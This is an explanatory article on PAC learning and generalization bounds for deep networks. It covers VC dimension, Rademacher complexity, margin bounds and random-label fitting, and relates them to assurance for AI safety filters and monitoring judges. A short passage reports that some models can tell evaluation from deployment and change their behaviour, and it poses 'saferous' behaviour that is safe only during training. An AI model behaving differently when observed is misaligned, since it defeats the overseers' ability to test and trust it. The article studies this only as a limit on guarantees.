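# Probably approximately correct and sample-complexity guarantees for deep learning: the gap between theory and practice

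## What a probably approximately correct guarantee says

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for proving that a program that learns from examples will also do well on new ones. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. A PAC theorem gives a number of examples that is enough for a learner to probably (with a stated probability) produce a rule that is approximately correct (wrong at most a stated fraction of the time). The number needed is the sample complexity of the problem. Mathematicians have proved such theorems for many simple families of rules, but deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, is harder to analyze. Deep networks often do well on new data, yet the textbook theorems, applied to them directly, either require more data than anyone has or give a limit on the error that is too high to be informative. Much of the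 later research tries to close that gap or to find another form of assurance that avoids it.

### The learning problem

Suppose a filter sorts messages into harmful and harmless, and its developers have a collection of messages that human readers have labeled. An example is one message with its label. A predictor is any function that takes a message and returns a label. A loss is a score for how bad a prediction is. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the fraction of mistakes.

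Learning theory models the source of the examples as a probability distribution D over pairs of messages and labels. Nobody needs to know what D is. The theory usually assumes that the examples are i.i.d., meaning drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Messages picked at random from a large archive come close to meeting this assumption, but fifty consecutive messages from one conversation don't, because each depends on the one before.

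The population risk of a predictor is its expected loss on a fresh example from D. Its training error, often called empirical risk, is its average loss on its training examples. Developers can compute the training error exactly, but they want to know the population risk. The generalization gap is the population risk minus the training error, and a generalization bound is an upper limit on the risk or the gap that holds with high probability. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a central aim of statistical learning theory as characterizing the gap between performance on training data and performance at deployment. That description fits the mathematics only if deployment inputs come from the same D as the training data, which is a demanding condition.

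Low training error alone is not evidence of low risk. A lookup table that stores every training message with its label, and labels everything else "harmless", has zero training error. But if half of all messages are harmful and messages rarely repeat, its population risk is close to one half, the same as tossing a coin. To rule out such predictors, the theory restricts the learner in advance to a hypothesis class H, the set of predictors from which it chooses. For example, H might contain every rule of the form "harmful if the message contains at least k words from this list". How far the training error can be trusted depends on how large or rich H is.

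A deep network is a function built as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, called parameters, and then applies a simple nonlinear operation to the result. The architecture determines the hypothesis class, because each setting of the parameters is one predictor and the class is made up of all the possible settings. Training usually starts from random settings and uses gradient descent, which measures the loss on a small batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower that loss, moves each parameter a small step in that direction, and repeats. Developers of large language models first train on an enormous body of text to predict the next word fragment (pretraining), and then on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want (fine-tuning). *Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security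 Institute (AISI), gives the scale as millions of steps over billions of parameters and trillions of word fragments.

### Valiant's definition

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) explains the probabilistic idea with an urn that holds a vast number of marbles of S types in unknown proportions. Someone wants to learn which types it contains by drawing a few marbles. Rare types may never turn up, so the person cannot be certain of finding all S. But Valiant proved that after 2h(S + ln h) draws, the unseen types make up less than 1/h of the urn with probability greater than 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, that is about 2,920 draws, whatever the proportions. The definition of learning likewise allows for both an unlucky sample and the chance that the learner misses something rare even when the sample is a lucky one.

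That definition concerned programs that recognize a concept from true-or-false features. The learner could request random positive examples of the concept and ask an "oracle" whether a particular case was positive. Valiant called a class of programs learnable if one algorithm worked for every program f in the class and every distribution over the positive examples of f. With probability at least 1 − 1/h, the algorithm had to find a program g in the class that accepted no negative examples and missed positive examples whose total probability was at most 1/h. The parameter h therefore controlled both the chance of failure and the size of the error. Valiant noted that two separate parameters would be more precise, and that other settings might call for allowing errors on both positive and negative examples.

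Later authors took up both suggestions. In the form now standard, the learner gets labelled examples of either kind and has no oracle. A hypothesis class H is PAC learnable if there are a learning algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that:

- for every error level ε and every failure probability δ between 0 and 1,
- for every distribution D whose labels some predictor in H gets entirely right,
- with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m(ε, δ) or more i.i.d. examples from D,
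- the algorithm returns a predictor with population risk at most ε.

The definition fixes the sample size m(ε, δ) before the distribution D, so the same number must suffice for every D. If the sample size could depend on D, a developer who does not know D would not know when to stop collecting data. The failure probability δ applies to the draw of the training set, which happens once, while the error level ε applies to the fresh inputs that follow. A developer who sets δ = 0.01 accepts a one-in-a-hundred chance that the training set is misleading, in which case the guarantee puts no limit on the predictor's error.

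The second clause, that some predictor in H is perfect, is the realizability assumption. It is often false. For example, two readers may disagree about whether a message is harmful, and then no function of the message can match both. Agnostic PAC learning drops the assumption and allows any D, but its guarantee is weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor's population risk is at most ε above the lowest risk that any member of H achieves. If the best rule in the class is wrong 30 percent of the time, an agnostic learner with ε = 0.05 may be wrong 35 percent of the time and still satisfy the guarantee.

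Unlike the version above, Valiant's definition also required the algorithm to run in time polynomial in h, the size of the target program and the number of variables. This requirement was central for Valiant, who wanted to know what a machine could feasibly learn. Many later authors separate the question of how many examples suffice from the question of how much computation it takes to use them. For some classes, a modest sample is enough but a fast algorithm probably doesn't exist. The derivation that follows counts only examples.

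### From one predictor to a whole class

Suppose that H is finite, with |H| members, and that every loss lies between 0 and 1. How many examples do we need for the training error to reliably approximate the population risk?

Start with a single predictor, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Its losses on the m examples are then m independent draws of a number between 0 and 1, and the mean of each draw is the population risk. An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding limits how far the average of such draws can stray from the mean:

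Pr( |training error − population risk| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Nothing about D enters on the right-hand side. For ε = 0.05, 1,060 examples bring the probability of a larger deviation down to 0.01.

That does not yet cover learning, because a learner picks its predictor after seeing the data, based on how well it does on them. Suppose 1,000 predictors each label ten training examples by tossing a fair coin. Any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62 percent. When that happens, a learner that searches for the lowest training error will select a predictor with zero training error and a population risk of one half.

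The remedy is to demand that no predictor in the class be misleading. The union bound is the elementary fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Apply it to the |H| events "this predictor's training error is more than ε away from its population risk". Each has probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²), so

Pr( some predictor in H has a deviation above ε ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2mε²).

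Now require the right-hand side to be at most δ and solve for m:

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, training error is within ε of population risk for every predictor in H at once. This property, called uniform convergence, holds regardless of how the learner chooses its predictor, whether by gradient descent, exhaustive search or guessing. It implies agnostic learnability. Let ĥ be the predictor with the lowest training error and h* the one with the lowest population risk. The risk of ĥ is at most its training error plus ε. Its training error is at most that of h*, which is at most the risk of h* plus ε. The risk of ĥ is therefore at most the risk of h* plus 2ε. To guarantee a risk within 0.05 of the best in the class, the formula needs ε = 0.025, which requires four times as many examples as ε = 0.05.

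The realizable case needs fewer examples. A predictor with population risk above ε labels m independent examples all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). By the union bound, m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are then enough for any learner that returns a predictor with no training mistakes. The sample size grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε² because a single mistake is enough to rule out a bad predictor, whereas distinguishing an error rate of 20 percent from one of 25 percent takes many mistakes.

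### A thousand predictors and a million parameters

With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and a class of 1,000 predictors, 2|H|/δ in the general formula is 200,000. Its natural logarithm is 12.2, and dividing by 2ε² = 0.005 gives about 2,440 examples. In the realizable case, 231 are enough. A single predictor required 1,060, so choosing among a thousand little more than doubles the number of examples. Because this number grows with the logarithm of the class size, doubling the class always adds only ln 2 / 0.005, or about 139 examples. Sample sizes like these make the theorem practical for a hand-built set of rules.

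Suppose a small neural network has one million parameters, compared with the billions in a language model, and each is stored as a 32-bit number. The network is then specified by 32 million bits, so the class has 2 to the power 32 million members. Each bit doubles the class and, as before, requires another 139 labelled examples. The total is about 4.4 billion examples, or some 4,400 per parameter. Assuming realizability would reduce the total to about 444 million.

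The same formula, solved for ε, shows what happens to a developer who has less data than that. With probability at least 1 − δ,

population risk ≤ training error + √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) ).

With one million examples, the square root is about 3.3, so the bound says that the network's error rate is at most its training error plus 330 percentage points. This holds for any predictor, since no error rate exceeds 100 percent. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning it is no better than what random guessing or the range of the loss already ensures. For this network, the added term falls below 1 only after 11 million examples, and below one half, the error rate of a coin toss between two equally common labels, only after 44 million.

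A vacuous bound is a correct theorem, and it is not evidence that the network generalizes badly. The network may have a population risk of 2 percent even though the bound is too loose to show it. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) states that PAC bounds tighten with more observations and loosen with a larger hypothesis space or a higher required confidence. In deep learning, the size of the hypothesis space has a much larger effect than the other two factors. Finer measures of richness, such as the VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way), can replace the raw count of hypotheses, but *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) still describes the classical bounds as "typically vacuous" for modern networks.

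### Why people who want assurance care

Testers can run an AI system on only a limited number of inputs, and its users will supply others. Any claim that the system is safe to use therefore rests on an inference from tested inputs to untested ones. This inference is difficult because, as AISI notes, infinitely many functions agree with the training data but differ elsewhere. A PAC theorem is attractive because it makes the inference explicit, stating every assumption and giving a numerical bound.

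The number would be useful for the language-model judges that Lamb and colleagues study, which read another model's output and decide whether to block it. Developers already deploy such judges at scale, largely without formal guarantees on how often they are wrong. Funders are also putting new money into the mathematics. In the UK, ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* describes a public research programme that aims to base "provable safety" on scientific models and mathematical proofs. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of Berkeley in September 2026. *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* (Jackson) reports that the institute's first ten million dollars came from the funder Coefficient Giving. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute aims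 to develop methods for quantifying the risks of AI.

How much assurance would a non-vacuous bound give? Less than the word "guarantee" suggests, even if every step of the proof is sound.

Uniform convergence limits the gap between training error and risk, but the training error itself can still be high. A class containing only the filter that calls every message harmless has an excellent generalization bound, yet the filter is useless because it never flags anything. If the lowest error training can reach on the sample is 20 percent, a gap of at most 0.05 guarantees a risk of at most 25 percent. Whether gradient descent will find a predictor with low training error is a separate question that depends on optimization and on how well the class fits the task.

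The guarantee also requires that inputs in use come from the distribution that supplied the sample. For a judge, Lamb and colleagues explain that the monitored model's weights, its system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer), its procedure for generating text and the distribution of users' prompts must all stay the same. If any of these changes in a way that alters the distribution, someone has to recompute the certificate. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates the importance of this requirement with a philosophical puzzle. Behaviour is "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise, where the condition holds throughout training and fails at deployment. Training on safe responses is therefore also training on saferous ones. In PAC terms, the safe and saferous predictors have exactly the same population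 risk on the training distribution, so no amount of data from that distribution, and no theorem about it, gives grounds for choosing between them.

The condition can be ordinary. Some models can distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert report led by Yoshua Bengio. Where a model can do this, the inputs in evaluation differ detectably from those in use, so the i.i.d. assumption has already failed. Valiant considered it a virtue of the definition that teacher and learner have to agree only on natural inputs, and that their behaviour on unnatural ones "is irrelevant". That is reasonable for a robot that learns to recognize elephants (Valiant's example), but much less so for a filter whose users include people who compose unnatural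 inputs on purpose.

The theorem also does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct. The risk is an average over D, and the mistakes can fall anywhere. If 4 percent of messages are in Welsh, a filter can misjudge every Welsh message and one in a hundred of the rest, and still have a population risk below 0.05. At a million messages a day, a risk of 0.05 permits 50,000 mistakes, which could all be on the most important messages. AISI makes a similar point about attackers, that an argument about average behaviour does not give high assurance if someone can force the system into its rare unsafe states.

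The choice of loss also limits the conclusion. A bound on the rate of wrong labels doesn't cover anything else a developer may have wanted from the system. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) tries to cover more by treating the requirements themselves as the sample. Each requirement consists of a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold, and the question is whether one predictor that meets the sampled requirements will also meet unseen ones from the same source. The form of the inference is unchanged, and somebody still has to supply a distribution of requirements that resembles the ones that will matter in use.

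## Measuring the capacity of a class of models

The sample-size formula derived above contains the logarithm of |H|, the number of predictors in the class, so it gives no finite sample size when the class is infinite. Yet some infinite classes are easy to learn. Suppose a filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on ten messages with ten different scores they produce only eleven different labellings, because moving the threshold between two neighbouring scores changes no labels. Learning theorists therefore measure the capacity of an infinite class by the predictions its members can make on a finite set of points.

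### Shattering and the VC dimension

The growth function Π(m) of a class is the largest number of different labellings that its members can produce on any m points. For thresholds it is m + 1. With two possible labels it is at most 2^m, and a class shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of that set. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, its VC dimension is infinite.

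A class has VC dimension d if it shatters at least one set of d points and no set of d + 1. For example, in the class of intervals on a line, each predictor labels a number positive if it lies between a and b. Given two points, an interval can contain neither, either one alone, or both, so the class shatters them. Given three, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one, so the class shatters no set of three points and its VC dimension is 2.

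Half-planes, the predictors that label one side of a straight line in the plane positive, have VC dimension 3. They can shatter any three points that don't lie on one line, since a line can separate any one of the points from the other two or leave all three on the same side. They can't shatter any set of four points. If one of the four lies in the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from those three. Otherwise the four are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, and no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

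In these examples the VC dimension is close to the number of adjustable parameters, but this doesn't always hold. The class "positive if sin(θx) is above zero" has only one parameter, θ, but its VC dimension is infinite, because for any number of well-chosen points, some θ makes the curve oscillate to match any given pattern of labels.

### From counting predictors to counting labellings

The Sauer–Shelah lemma says what a finite VC dimension does to the growth function. If the VC dimension is d, then

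Π(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For m ≥ d the sum is at most (em/d)^d. The number of labellings can double with each new point up to m = d, and after that it grows only like a polynomial. On 100 points, half-planes produce at most 166,751 labellings out of about 10^30 conceivable ones.

It is tempting to put Π(m) in the place of |H| in the union bound, but two predictors that agree on the whole training sample can still have different population risks. The standard proof gets around this with an imaginary second sample of m examples, often called a ghost sample. If some predictor's training error is far from its population risk, then its training error is probably also far from its error on the ghost sample. That comparison involves only 2m points, on which the class has at most Π(2m) distinct behaviours. For each behaviour,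 randomly swapping examples between the two samples shows that a large difference is unlikely, and the union bound then runs over Π(2m) behaviours instead of |H| predictors:

Pr( some predictor in H has a deviation above ε ) ≤ 4 Π(2m) exp(−mε²/8)

By the lemma, ln Π(2m) grows only like d ln m, so the exponential eventually wins.

The constants in this inequality are poor, so for half-planes with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 it requires about 139,000 examples. If a computer stores the line's three coefficients as 32-bit numbers, the class is finite, with 2^96 members, and the cruder formula of the previous section requires only about 14,400. More careful proofs reduce the requirement to a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which doesn't depend on the precision of the numbers.

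### The fundamental theorem

For two labels, and apart from a technical condition on the class, these statements about H are equivalent:

- H has finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for H, with one sample size m(ε, δ) that works for every distribution.
- H is agnostically PAC learnable.
- H is PAC learnable in the realizable setting.

Each statement implies the one below it. The ghost-sample argument gives uniform convergence, agnostic learning follows from uniform convergence as shown in the previous section, and the realizable case is the special case in which the best risk is zero. We still need to show that the last statement implies the first.

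If H has infinite VC dimension, then for any sample size m it shatters some set of 2m points. Let D be the uniform distribution over these points, and let fair coin tosses determine their labels. Some member of H gets every label right whatever the tosses give, so the problem is realizable. The learner sees at most m of the points, so a fresh example is an unseen point with probability at least one half, and the learner can only guess its label. The learner's risk therefore averages at least one quarter for every m.

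This argument uses a worst-case distribution. A guarantee that covers every D requires a finite VC dimension, but a learner may still do well on a particular D even if the VC dimension is infinite.

### How few examples are enough

In the realizable setting, a learner that makes no training mistakes needs at most on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved a lower bound in 1989 without the ln(1/ε) factor, and for decades nobody knew whether any learner could avoid that factor. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) explain in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that part of the difficulty is that some learners with zero training error are suboptimal, so the right algorithm had to be found first.

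Steve Hanneke found one in 2016, building on work by Hans Simon. It trains predictors on many overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote, and it reaches the optimal rate,

m of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε.

That method had little practical impact, in part because the number of sub-samples grows polynomially with the data and each is a sizeable part of the whole. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, a much older method, does equally well. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, draws random sub-samples from the training set, trains on each and takes a vote. Larsen showed that a logarithmic number of sub-samples is enough.

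Rawal and Zhivotovskiy reduced the number of predictors to three. Their learner splits the data into three equal blocks, trains one predictor on each block to make no mistakes there, and takes a majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two predictors are wrong, and because the blocks are independent, the predictors' mistakes overlap little. However, "optimal" refers to the rate, and the theorem limits the risk only to 10^7 times (d + ln(1/δ))/m. For half-planes and δ = 0.01, that limit drops below 1 only after 76 million examples. The proof was designed to establish the form of the bound rather than a practical sample size.

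### More than two labels

The VC dimension is defined only for problems with two labels, but an image classifier may choose among thousands. The DS dimension replaces it for such problems and is named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who proposed it in 2014. A class DS-shatters d points if some finite, non-empty set of its labellings of those points contains, for each labelling in the set and each point, another labelling that differs only at that point. With two labels, such a set must contain all 2^d labellings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

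Brukhim and colleagues showed in 2022 that a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension, d, is finite. Their upper bound on the sample size grew like d^1.5, while the best lower bound grew like d. Pabbaraju closed this gap in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (2026) by proving a conjecture from the paper in which Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz introduced the dimension.

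Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured an upper bound on the density of a graph built from a finite set W of labellings of n points. Each labelling is a vertex, and for each point, every group of labellings that agree on all the other points forms an edge. The density is the sum of k − 1 over all edges, divided by |W|, where k is the number of labellings in an edge. The conjectured bound is a constant times the DS dimension d, regardless of n.

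Pabbaraju's proof starts from another 2026 result, by Hanneke and coauthors, that every real-valued function on W is a linear combination of monomials that each involve at most d of the n coordinates. Some |W| of these monomials therefore form a basis. For each coordinate i, the basis monomials that don't involve i are constant along every edge in direction i. They are also linearly independent, so there are at most as many of them as there are edges in that direction. The number of basis monomials that do involve i is then at least |W| minus the number of those edges, and this difference is exactly what those edges add to the count. Summing these differences over all coordinates gives |W| times the density. The sum is at most d|W|, because each of the |W| basis monomials involves at most d coordinates, so the density is at most d.

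With this bound, a learner can predict each of n points from the other n − 1 and make at most d mistakes in total. A majority vote over such predictors, trained on increasingly long prefixes of the data, needs at most 9.64 (d + ln(2/δ))/ε examples in the realizable case. This rate matches the lower bound, and replacing d^1.5 with d reduces that term by a factor of 100 when d = 10,000. The constant is also reasonable, giving 1,600 examples for half-planes with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

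### The VC dimension of deep networks

All these rates are proportional to the VC dimension, so the guarantee for a network depends on how large its VC dimension is. Most modern image networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. This makes the network a piecewise-linear function of its input. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that such a network with W parameters and L layers has VC dimension at most of order W L log W, and that some networks of that size reach order W L log(W/L).

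Depth multiplies capacity because later layers can decode information stored in earlier weights. In the lower-bound construction, one weight stores the desired labels of many points as the digits of a long binary fraction. The first layer selects the right weight for the input, and the following layers read its digits a block at a time. No one trains networks to do this, but the VC dimension accounts for every possible setting of the parameters.

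*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes VGG, a network with 16 to 19 layers of weights. It has almost 140 million parameters, according to *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016), and was trained on about 1.3 million labelled images from ImageNet. Suppose it is used to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows an animal. With 16 layers, a base-2 logarithm and the unknown constant set to 1, W L log W is about 60 billion, more than 40,000 times the number of images. A finer version of the theorem gives a lower estimate, because it counts parameters near the output less and most of VGG's parameters are there. The bound is still too large to be useful, because the VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters, as *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic)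 Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) notes, and VGG has over 100 parameters per image.

If the VC dimension is at least 2m, the class can produce every labelling of some set of 2m points, so Π(2m) = 4^m. The right-hand side of the ghost-sample inequality then exceeds 1 for every ε up to 1, so the bound is vacuous.

VC-dimension bounds are also vacuous for small networks. Dziugaite and Roy trained ReLU networks on 55,000 images of handwritten digits to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and were wrong on 1.3 to 1.8 percent of test images. The best known upper bounds on their VC dimensions ranged from 26 million to 187 million. Even 72 units in the first layer are too many for a non-vacuous bound on this task, since each is connected to 784 pixels and together they have 56,448 weights, more than the number of training images.

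### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension looks for the worst set of points anywhere. Rademacher complexity measures the class on the sample actually drawn. Give each of the m training examples a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ask how well the class can match those signs. For a class F of functions,

R(F) = E[ max over f in F of (1/m) Σ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where z₁, …, z_m are the examples and the expectation is over the signs. (For an infinite class, read "max" as the least upper bound.) A single function has complexity 0, since it agrees with random signs no better than chance. If the functions take the values ±1 and the class shatters the sample, some function matches every sign and the complexity is 1.

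To get a generalization bound, let F be the set of losses of the predictors in H, where each loss is between 0 and 1. Let G be the largest generalization gap of any predictor in H.

1. Replacing one training example changes G by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's for quantities of this kind, then implies that with high probability G is close to its expected value.
2. The population risk of a predictor is its expected error on a ghost sample. The expected value of G is therefore at most the expected maximum of the difference between ghost error and training error.
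3. Exchanging an example with its ghost counterpart leaves the distribution of the data unchanged but flips the sign of one term in the difference. Random signs can be inserted for free, and splitting the sum into its two halves gives at most twice the expected Rademacher complexity.
4. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces that expectation with the complexity on the sample at hand.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in H then satisfies

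population risk ≤ training error + 2R(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

For a class of finite VC dimension, this bound agrees with the earlier theory because R(F) is at most √(2 ln Π(m) / m). For intervals, with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the added terms total about 0.17.

If a network can fit any labels on its training set, its losses there can take every combination of 0 and 1. Their Rademacher complexity is then one half, which the factor of 2 turns into 1, so the bound is vacuous again. Standard image networks can fit even random labels. Measuring complexity on the actual sample is therefore not enough while H contains every setting of the weights. The class has to be smaller, and one way to shrink it is to limit the size of the weights instead of their number.

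### Margins and the size of the weights

A classifier network computes a score for each label and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin on an example is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. It is negative when the network is wrong, and a large positive margin means the scores could change considerably without changing the output.

Margins alone prove nothing, because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles all the margins and changes no prediction. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) therefore calls it critical to normalize them. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, divide by a measure of how strongly the network can amplify its input. The spectral norm of a layer's weight matrix A is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Since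 ReLUs don't stretch distances, the product of the spectral norms limits how far the output can move when the input moves by one unit. Their spectral complexity is

S = (product of the spectral norms) × ( Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i and bᵢ adds up the lengths of the weight vectors that feed its units. For a network whose layers start close to the identity map, bᵢ can measure the distance from the identity instead. Let B be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs and w the largest width of any layer. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every network and every γ > 0 at once, the population risk is at most

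(share of training examples with margin γ or less) + a term of order B S ln(w) / (γ√m) + a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/m),

up to further logarithmic factors. A larger γ makes the second term smaller, but more training examples then fall short of the margin.

The number of parameters enters the bound only through logarithms. A margin of γ tolerates small errors in the scores, so Bartlett and colleagues can bound the Rademacher complexity using a finite list of networks, chosen so that every network in the class gives nearly the same scores on the training inputs as one on the list. They build the list layer by layer, approximating each weight matrix by an average of k simple matrices from a fixed catalogue. The k needed depends on the size of the weights, the size of the data and the accuracy wanted, while the dimensions of the matrix affect only the length of the catalogue. The logarithm of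 the number of such averages is k times the logarithm of that length. An error in one layer passes through the later layers, each of which magnifies it by at most its spectral norm. Extra units whose weights are nearly zero barely increase the bound.

But the norms can still depend on width. In a square layer with h units whose weight vectors all have the same length, bᵢ/sᵢ is at least √h. For a network of ten such layers, each with 1,000 units and spectral norm 2, the product of the spectral norms is 1,024 and the other factor is at least 1,000, so S is at least a million. If the margins are about as large as the inputs are long, then with a million examples the second term is about 1,000 before any constants or logarithms, yet it is part of a limit on an error rate, which can't exceed 1. Even margins 1,024 times as large, roughly the most that such a network allows, would only reduce the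 term to about 1.

Norm-based bounds have also been loose when evaluated on real networks. Dziugaite and Roy had already found that the best norm-based Rademacher bounds of the time were vacuous on networks trained by gradient descent. *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018) compares bounds on VGG-19 and finds the earlier ones orders of magnitude worse than its own, with the spectral bound the closest. The earlier bounds are loose mainly because they use a product of norms, which assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as it can. This rarely happens with real data. *On Tighter Generalization Bound for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) plots several norm-based bounds for a VGG-19 on a logarithmic scale, leaving out the logarithmic factors. It notes that such plots are estimates, and that the bounds would be larger with the worst-case quantities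 that some of the theorems require.

Bartlett and colleagues used their bound mainly to compare tasks. They found, for example, larger normalized margins on handwritten digits than on small photographs. They also proved that if a class is defined only by a cap on the product of spectral norms, its Rademacher complexity grows in proportion to that cap, so no proof can remove the product without further assumptions about the weights or the data.

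The theorem also differs from the PAC definition in that a developer can't use it to decide in advance how many examples to collect. It can certify a finished network, but the norms and margins are known only after training, and Bartlett and colleagues point out that no analysis shows that gradient descent finds large-margin networks. Collecting more examples may also help less than the √m suggests. According to *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), plots in earlier studies imply that the weight norms of deep networks increase somewhat with the size of the training set, so the numerator of the bound can grow along with the denominator.

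## Why capacity bounds fail to explain trained networks

Capacity bounds are vacuous even for networks that make few mistakes on new data. This could be because the proofs are loose, in which case better proofs could tighten the bounds, or because the quantities in the bounds don't determine how well a trained network does. An experiment from 2016 showed that the second reason holds for bounds that depend only on the hypothesis class, so better proofs cannot fix those bounds.

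### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image networks on a real dataset and then on a copy in which they had replaced every label with a random one. They kept the architecture, the optimizer and its settings the same. Random labels have no connection to the images, so there is nothing to learn, and one might expect training to stall. It didn't. These are the accuracies, in percent, without any added regularization:

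| Network | Data | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | 100 / 85.75 | 100 / 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 100 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 100 / 52.39 | 100 / 10.48 |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | 99.53 / 59.80 | 95.20 / 0.11 |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so random guessing is right 10 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues replaced the images with random noise, and the networks still reached zero training error. Noise contains no information about the label, so any network's expected accuracy on new noise images is 10 percent. When they kept the real images but randomized some of the labels, the networks fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks evidently learned the remaining signal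 and memorized the random labels.

Large networks can, unsurprisingly, represent any labelling. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n inputs of dimension d. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that they land at n different positions, and gives each input a unit that switches on just before it. The leftmost input then activates one unit, the next activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be chosen from left to right, each setting the label of the next input without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, this takes 102,352 weights, a sixteenth of what the small Inception network has. The experiment also showed that ordinary gradient descent finds weights that fit random labels, taking only a small constant factor longer than on true labels.

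Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can match random signs, so training on random labels nearly measures it directly. In a two-label version of the task with m images, changing one sign changes the best achievable match by at most 2/m. By McDiarmid's inequality, the best match on a single random labelling of 50,000 images is therefore within 0.02 of the complexity with probability above 99.9 percent. If the network fits that labelling, the complexity is close to its maximum of 1.

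Any bound on the generalization gap that uses only the class, the images and the number of examples has the same value for true labels as for random ones, whether or not it is based on Rademacher complexity. With random labels, the small Inception network has a gap of about 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must be at least that large. With true labels the gap is about 14 points, but the bound still allows 90, which guarantees an accuracy of only about 10 percent, the same as guessing. Removing unused predictors from the class doesn't help if the class must still include the network that memorized the random labels. Zhang and colleagues note that the argument also rules out uniform stability, a worst-case measure of how much a training algorithm's output depends on any single example, which also ignores the labels.

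Regularization does not seem to explain why trained networks generalize. Developers commonly regularize networks by penalizing large weights (weight decay), switching off random units during training (dropout) or adding cropped and recoloured copies of the images (data augmentation). On CIFAR-10, augmentation and weight decay raised the small Inception network's test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. On ImageNet, the three methods together raised accuracy from 59.80 to 77.84 percent, but the unregularized network was already about 600 times as accurate as random guessing. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 still fitted 91 percent of the random ImageNet labels. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels once weight decay was on.

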